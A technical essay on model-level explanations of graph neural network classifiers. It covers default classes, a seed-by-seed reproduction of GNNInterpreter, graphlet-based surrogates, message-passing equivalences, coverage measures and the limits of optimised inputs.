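A network's final layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each logit. In the density classifier, the logit for "cyclic" is 20H − 19, and the logit for "acyclic" is always 0. If H is 0, the classifier predicts "acyclic" because of the −19, which does not depend on the graph. No node or edge provides positive evidence for that prediction. Wang and Shen call this the bias attribution issue, following *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021).

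Müller and colleagues found a clear example in BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which every graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. Their network predicts "house" if at least five nodes are in the state that represents a house, and "cycle" otherwise, so it has no description of a cycle. When they derived instance-level explanations from the decision trees, the explanation for a house highlighted all five of its nodes, but the explanation for a cycle highlighted only one node. According to *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), networks of this kind tend to be "lazy" and learn a default for one of the classes, so high accuracy does not show that they learned the intended concept for that class.

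Almost any graph without evidence for the other classes will score highly for a default class, so the explanation graph for that class may contain features that have no effect. The chlorine in XGNN's non-mutagenic graphs might be one of these. It is more useful to look for what is missing from many of the class's explanation graphs, then add it and see whether the prediction changes. The NO2 experiment does this for MUTAG, starting with graphs that the network nearly always labels non-mutagenic.

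A simple way to check for a default class is to run the network on random graphs. Wang and Shen used Gabriel graphs, whose nodes are points scattered on a plane. An edge joins two nodes if the circle with that edge as its diameter contains no other node. Their MUTAG network gave these graphs an average "non-mutagenic" probability of 0.93.

The standard deviation, 0.251, is almost the largest possible for probabilities with that average, so nearly all of them must have been close to 0 or 1. The network was almost certain of "non-mutagenic" for about 93% of the graphs and almost certain of "mutagenic" for the other 7%. Those 7% would be worth examining, because they contain something that triggers the mutagenic class and were found without a search.

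In the same check, Wang and Shen's Is_Acyclic classifier, which was 100% accurate on its test set, gave random Gabriel graphs an average probability of 0.857 of being acyclic. Gabriel graphs of this size nearly always contain cycles, so the classifier was wrong about most of them. It may recognise the grids, wheels, rings and ladders in its training data and label most other graphs acyclic.

Random graphs can also suggest the wrong default. The density classifier labels every connected graph with a cycle "cyclic", so it would give that label to nearly all Gabriel graphs, even though its bias favours "acyclic". This is because Gabriel graphs are dense, and the classifier uses density as evidence for "cyclic". Similarly, some of the randomly chosen atoms in MUTAG may be evidence for "non-mutagenic".

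Using several kinds of random graph makes this mistake less likely, and Saha and Bandyopadhyay did this when they identified a default class in their own network. Another option is to test a single node, which the density classifier correctly labels "acyclic" by default. For molecules, however, even a graph made only of carbon may not be neutral, since Gaines and colleagues' classifier gave its highest mutagenic margin to such a graph.

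### Rules that nobody thought to state

These experiments can only test rules that someone has proposed. Wang and Shen compared an explanation graph with a motif by eye and wrote down the similarities they noticed. Someone looking at five NO2 groups probably wouldn't propose counting the atoms that have three neighbours, each with at least two neighbours.

Some rules need more nodes than a small explanation graph has. Müller and colleagues also trained their network to distinguish question-and-answer threads on Reddit from ordinary discussions. The network finds users with many connections, then counts the users connected to them who also interacted with at least one other user. If there are 25 or more, it predicts "question and answer". An explanation graph limited to eight nodes could never satisfy this rule.

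In other cases, the picture may suggest structure that the network ignores. On a dataset of proteins, the network of Müller and colleagues only counts nodes of certain types and ignores the edges between them. A generated protein would still have edges, and a reader could mistake their arrangement for part of the explanation. Rewiring the edges while keeping the nodes would reveal the mistake.

Another check is to apply the proposed rule to the real dataset and compare its labels with the classifier's predictions. For MUTAG, one could choose a minimum number of NO2 groups and count how many of the 188 molecules the rule and the network label the same way. Disagreements would show where the rule is incomplete, even if no one yet knew what was missing. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because two different rules can give the same labels to all the real molecules, and then only constructed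 graphs can tell the rules apart.

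## How far the results depend on seeds, settings and measures

Wang and Shen derived their House-X rule from an explanation graph produced by a single search. GNNInterpreter starts each search from random values and draws random graphs during it, so a second search may produce a different graph, or one that the classifier assigns to another class. A number called the seed fixes all these random choices. Repeating the search with other seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

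Vasilcoiu and colleagues did this in a reproduction that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They tested four claims from the original paper:

1. GNNInterpreter's explanation graphs are faithful and realistic, and the method needs no domain knowledge to produce them.
2. The method works with different types of node and edge features.
3. Its graphs represent the target class better than XGNN's do.
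4. It takes much less time than XGNN.

### One hundred runs for each class

Wang and Shen trained 100 sets of edge probabilities per class to measure the average running time, but they did not report how the scores varied across the sets. Each class probability they published comes from a single run.

For the reproduction, Vasilcoiu and colleagues ran the public code 100 times for each of the 13 classes, with a different seed each time. They drew 1,000 graphs from each run. They counted a run as good if its graphs had an average probability of at least 0.9 for the target class, and as bad if the average was below 0.1 or the graphs were empty.

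| Class | Published average | Average of 100 runs | Best run | Good runs | Bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |
| Non-mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 87% | 0% |
| Green-Cyclic | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.000 | 22% | 0% |
| Acyclic (Cyclicity) | 1.000 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 37% | 40% |
| House | 0.918 | 0.787 | 0.991 | 41% | 8% |
| House-X | 0.999 | 0.276 | 0.999 | 11% | 63% |
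| Complete-4 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 0.995 | 6% | 91% |
| Complete-5 | 0.998 | 0.131 | 0.997 | 7% | 82% |
| Lollipop | 0.742 | 0.222 | 0.430 | 0% | 1% |
| Star | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |

For most of these classes, the best run comes close to the published figure, but the average is often far below it. At these success rates, running the method once for each of the four motif classes would give four good results about once in 5,300 attempts. Wang and Shen may have used better settings or picked out successful runs. Their paper does not mention seeds. Vasilcoiu and colleagues wrote to ask about them but received no reply. They also used newer versions of the software libraries, which could account for some of the difference.

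The reproduction reports a standard deviation next to each average, but this figure can make the results look more consistent than they are. It measures how much the 1,000 graphs from one run differ, averaged over the runs, and leaves out the differences between seeds. For Complete-4 it is only 0.020, although the runs ranged from 0.000 to 0.995 and the shares of good and bad runs imply a standard deviation between runs of at least 0.2.

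The figure is more useful for distinguishing kinds of failure. For Green-Cyclic it is 0.372, so a typical run produced both high-scoring and low-scoring graphs, and a user could discard the low-scoring ones. Most Complete-4 runs produced almost only low-scoring graphs, so the user would need to rerun the method with another seed.

Some of the averages are no better than those for random graphs. Random graphs averaged 0.214 for Lollipop in Wang and Shen's own test, almost the same as the 0.222 from 100 searches. For Acyclic, random graphs averaged 0.962, far above the 0.525 from the searches. The classifiers in the two studies may have differed, but a search that scores lower than random graphs has clearly gone wrong.

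### Settings that the paper leaves out

Vasilcoiu and colleagues tried the penalty weights from Wang and Shen's paper with five seeds, and the weights failed completely on two of the four datasets. On Motif they produced empty graphs, and on Shape every class had an average probability of 0.000. The notebooks accompanying the code contain very different values. For Complete-4, the weight of the size penalty is 10,000 in the paper and 1 in the notebook.

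The paper and the code also handle this weight differently, which may explain the gap. Wang and Shen write that they increase it gradually from 0 over the first 500 iterations. The latest version of the code starts it at 1 and multiplies it by 0.95 at each iteration until the class probability reaches 0.9. After that, the code multiplies it by 1.1 at each iteration if the graph is still too large.

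This rule can overshoot. Suppose the search finds a graph of the right class that is too large, and takes 50 iterations to shrink it. Over those iterations, the weight grows from 1 to about 117. If the graph then loses an edge that the class depends on, the probability drops and the weight starts to fall, but takes 93 iterations to return to 1. For much of that time, removing edges may still improve the objective more than restoring the class would.

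Vasilcoiu and colleagues saw a failure of this kind on the Acyclic class, where a run passed through larger graphs that had a high probability but ended at a smaller one with a probability of 0. They tried removing the adaptive weight and early stopping, and keeping the best graph from the whole run. This made the results less erratic, but the Motif graphs grew to a size of about 100, so they went back to the adaptive rule. The results on Motif also depended on the version of the code, as the latest version produced graphs of size 80 to 100 and the oldest produced graphs of size 20.

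In the end they tuned the settings for each dataset, keeping the paper's penalty weights for MUTAG, using the notebook's for Cyclicity and Motif, and changing the notebook's values for two of the Shape classes. The size limit, which controls the adaptive penalty and early stopping, also needs tuning, and the paper does not mention it. To set it, a user has to know roughly how large a meaningful graph would be, which is a form of domain knowledge.

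Even within the reproduction, the causes of differing results are hard to identify. For Lollipop, an early test with five seeds averaged 0.79, while the main experiment, with the same penalty weights and 100 seeds, averaged 0.22. Chance can hardly explain the difference, because the best of the 100 runs reached only 0.43. Something else probably changed between the two experiments, perhaps the version of the code.

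Five seeds are too few when successes are rare. At Complete-4's success rate of 6%, there is a 73% chance that all five runs fail. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), which tests an instance-level method with three seeds, cautions that a standard deviation from so few runs indicates only the order of magnitude of the noise. GNNInterpreter is not the only method with such problems. Chatupanyachotikul et al. (2025), in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, report convergence problems with a later method by Wang and Shen.

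### Why some searches fail

Vasilcoiu and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to small graphs. Fractional edges are supposed to make the objective change smoothly during the search, but in a small graph a single edge can change the class probability from 1 to 0. For example, removing one edge from a graph in Cyclicity can break its only cycle. The objective then behaves almost as if the edges were still discrete.

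In the density classifier, the effect of removing an edge depends on the size of the graph. Removing an edge from a connected graph with n nodes lowers the logit by 40/n, provided that no node is left isolated. In a ring of five nodes, this takes the logit from 1 to −7 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.0009. In a ring of 500 nodes, the logit falls by only 0.08. This classifier's logit changes steadily as an edge is gradually removed. A deeper network's logit might barely change until the last edge of a motif is nearly in place, so the gradient would offer little guidance before that point.

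But size cannot be the whole explanation. MUTAG has the smallest graphs of the four original datasets, averaging 18 nodes, and its searches were among the most reliable. Motif graphs average 57 nodes, and most searches for House-X, Complete-4 and Complete-5 failed.

The pattern's specificity seems to matter more. Vasilcoiu and colleagues give two explanations of this that are hard to reconcile. One is that Complete-4 and Complete-5 are difficult because they occur in random graphs more often than the House motifs and are therefore less distinctive. The other is that the search is unlikely to come across four or five nodes that are all joined to one another.

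The number of times each motif appears by chance supports the second account. If colours are ignored, a random 20-node graph in which each edge is present with probability one half contains on average about 14,500 Houses, 1,800 House-X motifs, 76 Complete-4s and 15 Complete-5s. The shares of good runs for these motifs, 41%, 11%, 6% and 7%, fall in nearly the same order. The comparison is only rough because colours make every motif rarer and change these ratios, but a House is still the easiest to find by accident.

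A run that never finds a graph the classifier recognises may have nothing to improve on. One House-X run was still at a probability of 0 after 2,000 iterations, while a run with another seed reached 0.9. Vasilcoiu and colleagues suggest starting with larger graphs, which would contain more motifs by chance but slow the search considerably.

### The House-X test that nobody could repeat

The reproduction did not test Wang and Shen's finding that false House-X motifs fool the classifier. Vasilcoiu and colleagues planned to repeat the whole procedure, starting by inferring a rule from their own explanation graphs. But they could not extract a rule from their graphs with a probability of 1, which were much larger than Wang and Shen's, so they never built false motifs.

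The later stages don't depend on GNNInterpreter. Anyone could attach the eight false motifs from the original paper to new base graphs and run the published classifier, which Vasilcoiu and colleagues had already loaded and found to be 99.66% accurate. This would test the claim about the classifier separately from GNNInterpreter. The reproduction instead casts doubt on whether a typical user of GNNInterpreter would have found the rule.

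One of their runs generated an exact House-X, but its class probability was only 0.62. The graphs that scored 1 were larger and harder to read. Yue and colleagues found that the embeddings of bare motifs lie far from those of whole graphs, so the classifier may assign a high probability only when a motif has some surrounding structure. If so, searching for the highest score would tend to add structure that obscures the motif.

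### One informative class on Reddit

To test the method on larger graphs, Vasilcoiu and colleagues added Reddit-Binary, a dataset of 2,000 discussion threads with users as nodes. One class comes from question-and-answer forums, with an average of 641 nodes per graph, and the other from discussion forums, averaging 218. The classifier was 86.5% accurate. They limited explanation graphs to 50 nodes so that people could read them, and used ten seeds because the runs needed a lot of computation.

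In the question-and-answer graphs, a few users were connected to many others, which fits a forum where a few experts answer many questions. The classifier gave these graphs an average probability of 0.845 for their class, and the best run reached 0.892. The discussion graphs averaged 0.989 but looked almost random, and random graphs of the same size had the same average. The classifier apparently defaults to "discussion", as Müller and colleagues' network did with Reddit threads.

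The more informative explanation therefore scored lower. None of its ten runs would reach the 0.9 threshold for a good run that the reproduction applied to the other datasets. Every discussion run would reach it, even though the graphs explain almost nothing.

Vasilcoiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that GNNInterpreter works better on large graphs. The question-and-answer class was the only one where they saw the graph shrink steadily while its probability rose. But the evidence comes from one class and ten seeds, and the size limit was 50 nodes rather than the 20 used in the other experiments. Hubs with many neighbours may also be easy to find in graphs of any size. The Star class in Shape has a single hub and small training graphs, and all 100 of its runs were good.

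### The four verdicts

On the first claim, Vasilcoiu and colleagues conclude that GNNInterpreter produces faithful and realistic graphs for Reddit-Binary but not reliably for the four original datasets. In an abstract of the same work on the NeurIPS website, they write that they could not validate the claim at all. This harsher conclusion seems closer to the evidence, since the exception for Reddit-Binary depends on one of its two classes and on how that class's graphs look. The need for tuning also counts against the part of the claim about domain knowledge.

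The experiments partly confirm the second claim. At least some runs succeeded on data with only node features and on data with only edge features, and the Reddit graphs have neither. The experiments did not include a dataset with both kinds of features. Wang and Shen had tested one, ColorConsistency, with mixed results.

They reject the third claim, that GNNInterpreter's graphs represent a class better than XGNN's. On MUTAG, the only dataset where they ran both, neither method's graphs looked clearly more like the real molecules. GNNInterpreter's class probability was higher for "mutagenic" (0.999 against 0.987), but XGNN's was higher for "non-mutagenic" (0.999 against 0.943). They also found GNNExplainer's graphs more realistic, since these contained carbon rings and, for the mutagenic class, an NO2 group. But GNNExplainer selects parts of a real molecule, which gives it a large advantage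 in realism.

The fourth claim held up. Based on the measured times on MUTAG, GNNInterpreter is about 49 times faster than XGNN. The reproduction reports "nearly 38 times", apparently because the two times differ by 38 seconds.

Failed runs hardly reduce this advantage on MUTAG, where most runs are good, but they matter much more elsewhere. On Motif, a run took 19 seconds and only 6% of runs for Complete-4 succeeded, so a user would need about 17 runs, or more than five minutes, to get one good result. XGNN is not an alternative on Motif, because Wang and Shen could not get acceptable results from it there.

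Tuning can take far longer than the runs. GNNInterpreter saves 38 seconds per run on MUTAG, so one extra hour of tuning cancels the saving from about 95 runs, and someone explaining two classes may need only a few runs. The whole reproduction took 15.26 hours of computing on one processor. At the average run times, the 1,300 runs on the original datasets account for about 6.9 of those hours. The rest includes tuning and classifier training, but not the time the researchers spent looking at graphs and deciding what to try next. Nobody has measured whether XGNN needs more or less tuning than GNNInterpreter.

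### What the usual measures miss

Wang and Shen defend class probability as a measure on the grounds that nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network. Comparing an explanation graph with a single supposed answer could be unfair if the network responds to several patterns. They argue that a probability close to 1 shows that the graph contains the features the network responds to.

The first part of this argument is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. The methods search for graphs with a high class score, so a high score mainly shows that the search succeeded. It doesn't identify the feature responsible, and a default class may not have one, as the near-random discussion graphs illustrate. A low score is more informative. The average of 0.077 for Complete-4 is good evidence that the graphs from most runs should not be used to explain that class.

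Probability also can't show which of two successful methods gives a better understanding of the classifier, for example when one averages 0.998 and the other 0.994. Yue and colleagues argue that GNNInterpreter needs so much manual tuning because no adequate measure existed for an automatic search over settings to maximise. They tried to supply one with their own validation score, but it depends heavily on density.

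Reporting only the best seed hides the failures. A method with a success rate of 6% has a 71% chance of at least one good run in 20 attempts, and a 99.8% chance in 100. A table of best results would make it look as reliable as a method that always works. Trying many seeds is acceptable, because a user can check the class probability of each result and discard the bad ones. But the user needs to know how many attempts to expect, and a comparison between methods is fair only if each gets the same number of attempts or amount of time.

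Choosing a seed by eye is riskier than choosing it by score. Suppose ten runs all reach a probability of 1, but only one produces a graph that resembles the true motif. If a paper shows only that graph, readers will conclude that the classifier has learned the motif, although the other nine graphs suggest that it responds to a less specific pattern.

The same problem affects any measure of how well an explanation graph matches the true motif, because such a measure assumes that the classifier learned the motif. For the density classifier, a ring would get a perfect score, while the complete graph, which reveals more about the classifier, would fail. Wang and Shen found the false House-X motifs only because their explanation graph did not match the true motif.

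This weakens the verdict on the third claim. Vasilcoiu and colleagues compared the graphs with real molecules, which shows whether the graphs are realistic but not whether they represent what the classifier responds to. The MUTAG classifier they loaded was only 83.3% accurate, against the 94.7% Wang and Shen reported, so there was less reason to expect its explanation graphs to match the chemistry. Even these accuracies are uncertain, since 83.3% would fit 15 correct answers on a test set of 18 molecules, where a single molecule changes the result by almost six percentage points.

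Agreement between seeds can be measured without a known answer, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the network. *GRAFT* (2026), which introduces a method for finding the node features a graph network relies on, compares the features selected for networks trained from different seeds. It divides the number of features that two selections share by the number that appear in either. The result ranged from 0.11 to 1.00, depending on the dataset and the type of network. But selecting the most frequent features in the data always scores 1.00, because this method ignores the network.

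It also matters whether the new seed is used for the search or for training the classifier. If the classifier stays fixed and only the search is repeated, different graphs mean that the search is unreliable or that the classifier assigns several patterns to the same class. If the classifier is retrained, it may have learned a different rule, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues studied networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Training with different seeds gave inconsistent explanations, which they trace to weak limits on how much an explanation may include. Combining several networks reduced the problem.

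### What a sound report would contain

A paper that presents explanation graphs for a classifier could avoid most of these problems by reporting the following:

- The classifier's trained weights, the code that defines it, and the number of graphs behind its test accuracy.
- Every setting of the search, including stopping rules and size limits, with the number of combinations tried and the time this took.
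- The results of at least 100 new seeds, which played no part in the tuning, for any method that runs in seconds. These should include the share of successful runs and the spread between runs, separately from the spread within each run.
- The scores of random graphs with the same number of nodes.
- Explanation graphs from several successful runs, chosen at random and not by appearance, and the share of successful runs that contain each feature the paper discusses.
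- A test of the proposed rule on newly built graphs, like the one with the false House-X motifs, and a repeat of the analysis on retrained classifiers.

For Complete-4, 6 of 100 runs succeeded, so the true success rate is probably between 2% and 13%. The median run scored below 0.1, a good result took about five minutes of computing on average, and random graphs scored 0.000. The search therefore usually fails, but a successful run scores well above chance. The published average of 1.000 doesn't show how often the search fails.

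## Whether one high-scoring graph can represent a class

Suppose a search returns the same graph from every seed, with a class probability of 1. The search shows only that the classifier accepts this one graph. For the graph to show what the classifier has learned about the class, it must also contain something the classifier uses to recognise most real members of the class, and a person must be able to work out which part of the graph that is.

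Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, dispute this inference. In a revision of June 2025, they list three assumptions behind earlier model-level methods:

1. The graph with the highest classification confidence is representative of the class.
2. One explanation is enough for a whole class.
3. People can trust an explanation without further checks.

The first assumption fails if a classifier has learned some patterns only partly. Suppose it assigns real molecules with fused rings a 0.8 probability of being mutagenic, but assigns a probability of 1 to a dense cluster of carbon atoms that occurs in no real molecule. A search for the highest-scoring graph would return the cluster, even though the fused rings explain the classifier's predictions on real molecules.

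A single explanation can also miss much of a class. Lu and colleagues found two kinds of discussion thread in Reddit-Binary. In one, replies branch repeatedly, while in the other, most replies go to a few central users, with much less branching. A graph full of branches cannot explain how the classifier recognises the second kind.

With synthetic data, a user can judge whether to trust an explanation by comparing it with the known motif, but a new dataset has no known motif to compare it with. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with GIN-Graph and aim to reduce the reliance on human expertise in future work.

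### Describing real graphs by their small parts

GNNAnatomy uses real graphs instead of generating new ones. It describes each graph by its graphlets, which are the possible shapes of a small connected graph. There are 2 graphlets with three nodes, 6 with four and 21 with five, so 29 numbers describe a graph. Each number is one graphlet's share of all the connected pieces of its size in the graph. For example, a triangle with one extra node attached has three connected pieces of three nodes, one triangle and two paths, so the shares are 1/3 and 2/3.

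A simpler model, called a surrogate, then learns to predict the classifier's output from these 29 numbers, a process known as distillation. The surrogate has a single layer, so its weights show how much each graphlet contributes to each class. The explanation for a class is the graphlet that best separates that class from the others. Users can also select a subset of graphs on a map and get a separate explanation for it.

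Lu and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with four graph convolution layers and maximum pooling. They gave every node the same starting vector, so the classifier could use only a graph's structure.

| Dataset | Class | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Lollipop | Four nodes all joined to one another, plus a fifth node |
| Shape | Wheel | A triangle with a two-node chain |
| BA-2Motifs | House | A triangle |
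| BA-2Motifs | Cycle | A five-node cycle |
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | A six-node ring together with the shape of a nitro group |
| Reddit-Binary | Discussion | A star with an extra branch |
| Reddit-Binary | Question and answer | Two sets of nodes, each node joined to all those in the other set |

An earlier version of the paper, which used a more complicated surrogate, gives figures for some of these patterns. In BA-2Motifs, the share of triangles correlated with the classifier's output at 0.79, and removing the triangles from the surrogate's input lowered its confidence in the House class by 0.31 on average. On MUTAG, the classifier was 82% accurate without any atom-type information, and the share of six-node rings correlated with its output at 0.68. This share was lower for mutagens because fused rings create many six-node pieces that are not rings. Lu and colleagues concluded that the number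 of fused rings separated the classes, which agrees with the 1991 chemistry and with the rule that Müller and colleagues read from their decision trees.

These explanations depend on how closely the surrogate follows the classifier. Lu and colleagues measured this by the cosine similarity between the two models' class probabilities, which was 0.994 on MUTAG and 0.968 on BA-2Motifs. But two models can have a high cosine similarity and still predict different classes. If one gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, their similarity is 0.92. Lu and colleagues also removed rings from the molecules themselves and compared the classifier's new output with the surrogate's. The average similarity was 0.945, so the models could have disagreed on quite a few molecules.

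*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) warns that removing a pattern from a graph may leave a graph that no longer resembles the training data. The classifier's confidence may then drop because of this mismatch, even if the pattern was unimportant.

Some of the explanations also go beyond what the classifier could have learned. For MUTAG, Lu and colleagues say that their method identifies NO2 and NH2 groups, but this classifier cannot tell nitrogen from carbon, and an NH2 group is a single node in these graphs. The method found a branching shape, and the identities of its atoms came from chemical knowledge.

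In BA-2Motifs, triangles occur only in House graphs and five-node cycles only in Cycle graphs. A surrogate trained on these graphs cannot show whether the classifier detects a cycle or just the absence of a house. Müller and colleagues' network did the latter.

Graphlets can also hide a difference that affects the classifier's prediction. In both a ring of six or more nodes and a long path, every connected piece of up to five nodes is a path, so the two graphs have identical graphlet shares. The density classifier classifies a ten-node ring as cyclic and a ten-node path as acyclic, but no surrogate could reproduce both predictions from these 29 shares.

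Even so, the results for Reddit-Binary support the case against a single explanation. For one group of threads, the branching star was most closely related to the predictions. For another group, in which the two classes looked more alike, the best pattern came from the question-and-answer class, with a correlation of 0.67. When Lu and colleagues removed the branching star from the surrogate's input, most graphs moved towards "question and answer", which suggests that this was the network's default. The default appeared to be "discussion" in the networks studied by Müller and colleagues and by Vasilcoiu and colleagues, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another, even on the same dataset.

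### A ring and two triangles

Message passing can make two very different graphs equivalent, as with the coloured cube and Complete-4. This can happen even when the nodes have no features. For example, a six-node ring and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. Suppose every node starts with the value 1 and each layer adds a node's own value to those of its neighbours.

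| Stage | Each node in the ring | Each node in the triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| After layer 2 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| After layer 3 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |

Both graphs have a mean and maximum of 27 and a sum of 162. Learned weights make no difference, because every node applies the same weights to the same inputs. In a graph convolutional network, each node takes one third of its own value and one third of each neighbour's, so all nodes still have equal values at every layer. Starting with the number of neighbours doesn't distinguish the graphs either, because every node has 2.

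The two graphs therefore have the same embedding, logits and probabilities. A search guided by the score cannot distinguish them, and neither can GNNInterpreter's similarity term, which compares embeddings. Which one the user sees depends on other parts of the method. XGNN would show the ring because it builds only connected graphs. A generator trained on molecules would probably show the ring too, because six-carbon rings are common in molecules.

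The problem remains even with atom types. Naphthalene has two fused six-carbon rings, while another molecule has two five-carbon rings joined by a single bond. Without hydrogens, both have ten carbons and eleven bonds. In each, two adjacent carbons have three neighbours, four carbons are next to one of those two, and the remaining four are further away. Each carbon has the same kinds of neighbours as its counterpart in the other molecule, so their values agree after any number of layers. A MUTAG classifier that receives only atom types must therefore give both molecules the same score, even though only naphthalene has fused rings.

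The same reasoning limits what Lu and colleagues can conclude about triangles. They warn that the classifier might label any graph with a triangle as House. But for every graph with triangles, one can build a graph without any that gets the same score:

1. Make two copies of the graph's nodes, without the edges.
2. For each original edge between nodes u and v, join u in the first copy to v in the second, and v in the first copy to u in the second.

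Each node has the same kinds of neighbours as before, so its values do not change. Every edge now crosses between the copies, so any walk that returns to its starting node has an even number of steps, which rules out triangles. Applying the procedure to a single triangle gives the six-node ring.

With mean or maximum pooling, the new graph has the same embedding as the original. So for every House graph in BA-2Motifs, there is a graph twice as large that contains no triangle and has exactly the same House probability. The network can detect only patterns in how many neighbours nodes have, how many their neighbours have, and so on. In this dataset, a triangle is a good sign of the pattern it detects.

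### A class with several patterns

A graph that the classifier assigns to a class with a probability of 1 may show only one of several patterns that the classifier recognises for that class. Saha and Bandyopadhyay built a dataset to test whether the class score reveals this. Graphs in one class contained either a star or a lollipop, and graphs in the other contained either a grid or a tree. For each class, they compared a set of explanations of one type, such as stars alone, with a set that included both types. The two sets had similar average scores, although the first left out one of the class's two patterns.

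They therefore propose a second measure, coverage. It is the share of real graphs put in a class by the classifier that have an explanation within a fixed distance of their embedding. In the basic version, the class probability can change by at most 0.5 over that distance. This is generous, since an explanation with a probability of 1 could cover a graph with a probability of 0.5.

The sets with both types of pattern had much higher coverage. Saha and Bandyopadhyay then generated ten explanations per class with each of three existing methods. The results for "mutagenic" in MUTAG were:

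| Method | Class probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.966 | 0.773 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.987 | 0.411 |
| PAGE | 0.992 | 0.778 |

GNNInterpreter's graphs had a higher class probability than XGNN's but covered far fewer of the molecules. The margin of error for coverage was ±0.117, too small to explain the difference. Many of GNNInterpreter's graphs were also redundant, since a molecule covered by at least one of its ten graphs was close to about 7.6 of them on average.

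A class may also have no general pattern to show. In a dataset of 41,127 molecules, about 4% of which inhibit HIV, GNNInterpreter's explanations for the inhibitors covered 81% of the class but had an average probability of only 0.449. Saha and Bandyopadhyay suspected that the classifier had memorised particular molecules. They took 50 molecules that it labelled as inhibitors and deleted one random atom from each. This changed the label for 67% of them, and deleting three atoms changed it for 94%. Memorisation would explain these results, but the classifier might instead be assigning damaged molecules to the much larger class of non-inhibitors.

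### Lessons from optimised images

Before anyone generated explanation graphs, researchers had studied how images can score highly without containing recognisable patterns. Wang and Shen cite a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on unrecognisable images that networks classify with high confidence. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether an optimised image reveals how a network handles ordinary photographs.

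They first showed that someone who controls a network can choose what its optimised images look like. Suppose that F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is a unit that responds to doughnuts. A third unit, E, gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an optimised image. These can feed a new unit A:

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

If k is large enough, A equals F on photographs and D on optimised images. An optimised image used to explain A would show a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues rearranged the optimised images of a whole layer in this way. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

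In a different network, they added units that stay inactive on natural photographs and respond only to unusually strong activations, which optimised images tend to produce. This made the optimised images of all 512 units in a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both tricks should in principle work on graph classifiers. The layers after pooling are ordinary layers, so they could include the same circuit. An explanation graph is often easy to distinguish from real graphs, for instance by its number of edges per node. A method that uses only pieces of real graphs would be harder to fool. But Geirhos and colleagues experimented only with image networks, so their success rates do not apply to graph classifiers.

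Their next test used an unmodified network, Inception-V1. For each layer, they compared the activations caused by optimised images with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. It was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processed the optimised images differently from real photographs through most of its layers, even though it gave them a high class score.

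Coverage is the nearest graph equivalent described so far, but it compares only final embeddings and so could miss the problem, because the images became more similar to photographs in the later layers. One could repeat the image test on a graph classifier by pooling the node vectors after every layer and comparing explanation graphs with real graphs of the same class. A large difference would be a reason to doubt an explanation, though agreement would not prove it correct.

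Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone can predict about a function after seeing only its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always guessing halfway between the two values. No method is even guaranteed to predict correctly whether a new input will score closer to the highest or lowest value.

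The theorem concerns continuous inputs, such as pixel values, so it does not directly cover graphs, where each edge is either present or absent. Its main idea still applies, because two classifiers can share a highest-scoring graph and differ elsewhere. For example, a density rule and a cycle counter both give the complete graph their highest score but differ on a triangle beside a long path. The highest- and lowest-scoring graphs are enough to determine a classifier only if its score is known to be a linear function of a single number, since two points determine a line. For connected graphs, the density classifier's logit is a linear function of edges per node, but a user would have to know this already to infer the rule from the two extremes.

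### What an extreme can establish

The theorem applies to a user who must predict from the extremes alone, but someone with an explanation graph can also change it, run the classifier again and compare the result with real examples. Geirhos and colleagues accept this use, recommending optimised images for exploration but not confirmation, and always alongside other methods.

An extreme graph is especially useful for exploration because real graphs combine many features. In BA-2Motifs, every house has a triangle, an extra edge and two adjacent nodes with at least three neighbours, so real House graphs cannot show which of these the classifier needs, however many are examined. A search outside the data can find a graph with only some of these features, as it did with the complete graph for density and with GNNInterpreter's imperfect House-X for colours and neighbours.

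One graph can also disprove a rule, though it cannot establish one. Gaines and colleagues' all-carbon graph had a positive mutagenic margin, so their classifier can predict "mutagenic" without a nitro group. If a solver proves that even the best five-node graph has a negative margin for a class, no graph of that size can receive that label. Both conclusions hold even if the graph is unrealistic or atypical.

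For the same reason, low coverage doesn't justify discarding a high-scoring graph. For the default class in Saha and Bandyopadhyay's four-shape dataset, the high-scoring random graphs had much lower coverage than the correct shape, and this mismatch between score and coverage suggested that the class was the default. Either measure alone would have missed this, since the score made the random graphs look typical of the class and coverage favoured the correct shape.

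One graph may not represent a whole class, but generating several can address this if they differ enough. XInsight tries to get varied graphs by sampling them in proportion to their reward. *Graphon-Explainer* (Saha and Bandyopadhyay, 2024) instead learns a distribution that approximates the class as the classifier has learned it. It represents this distribution with a graphon, a function that gives the probability of an edge between two nodes, given a position from 0 to 1 for each. To draw a graph, one picks a random position for each node, then joins each pair with the probability the function gives. Saha and Bandyopadhyay report that their method generates diverse patterns on synthetic and real data.

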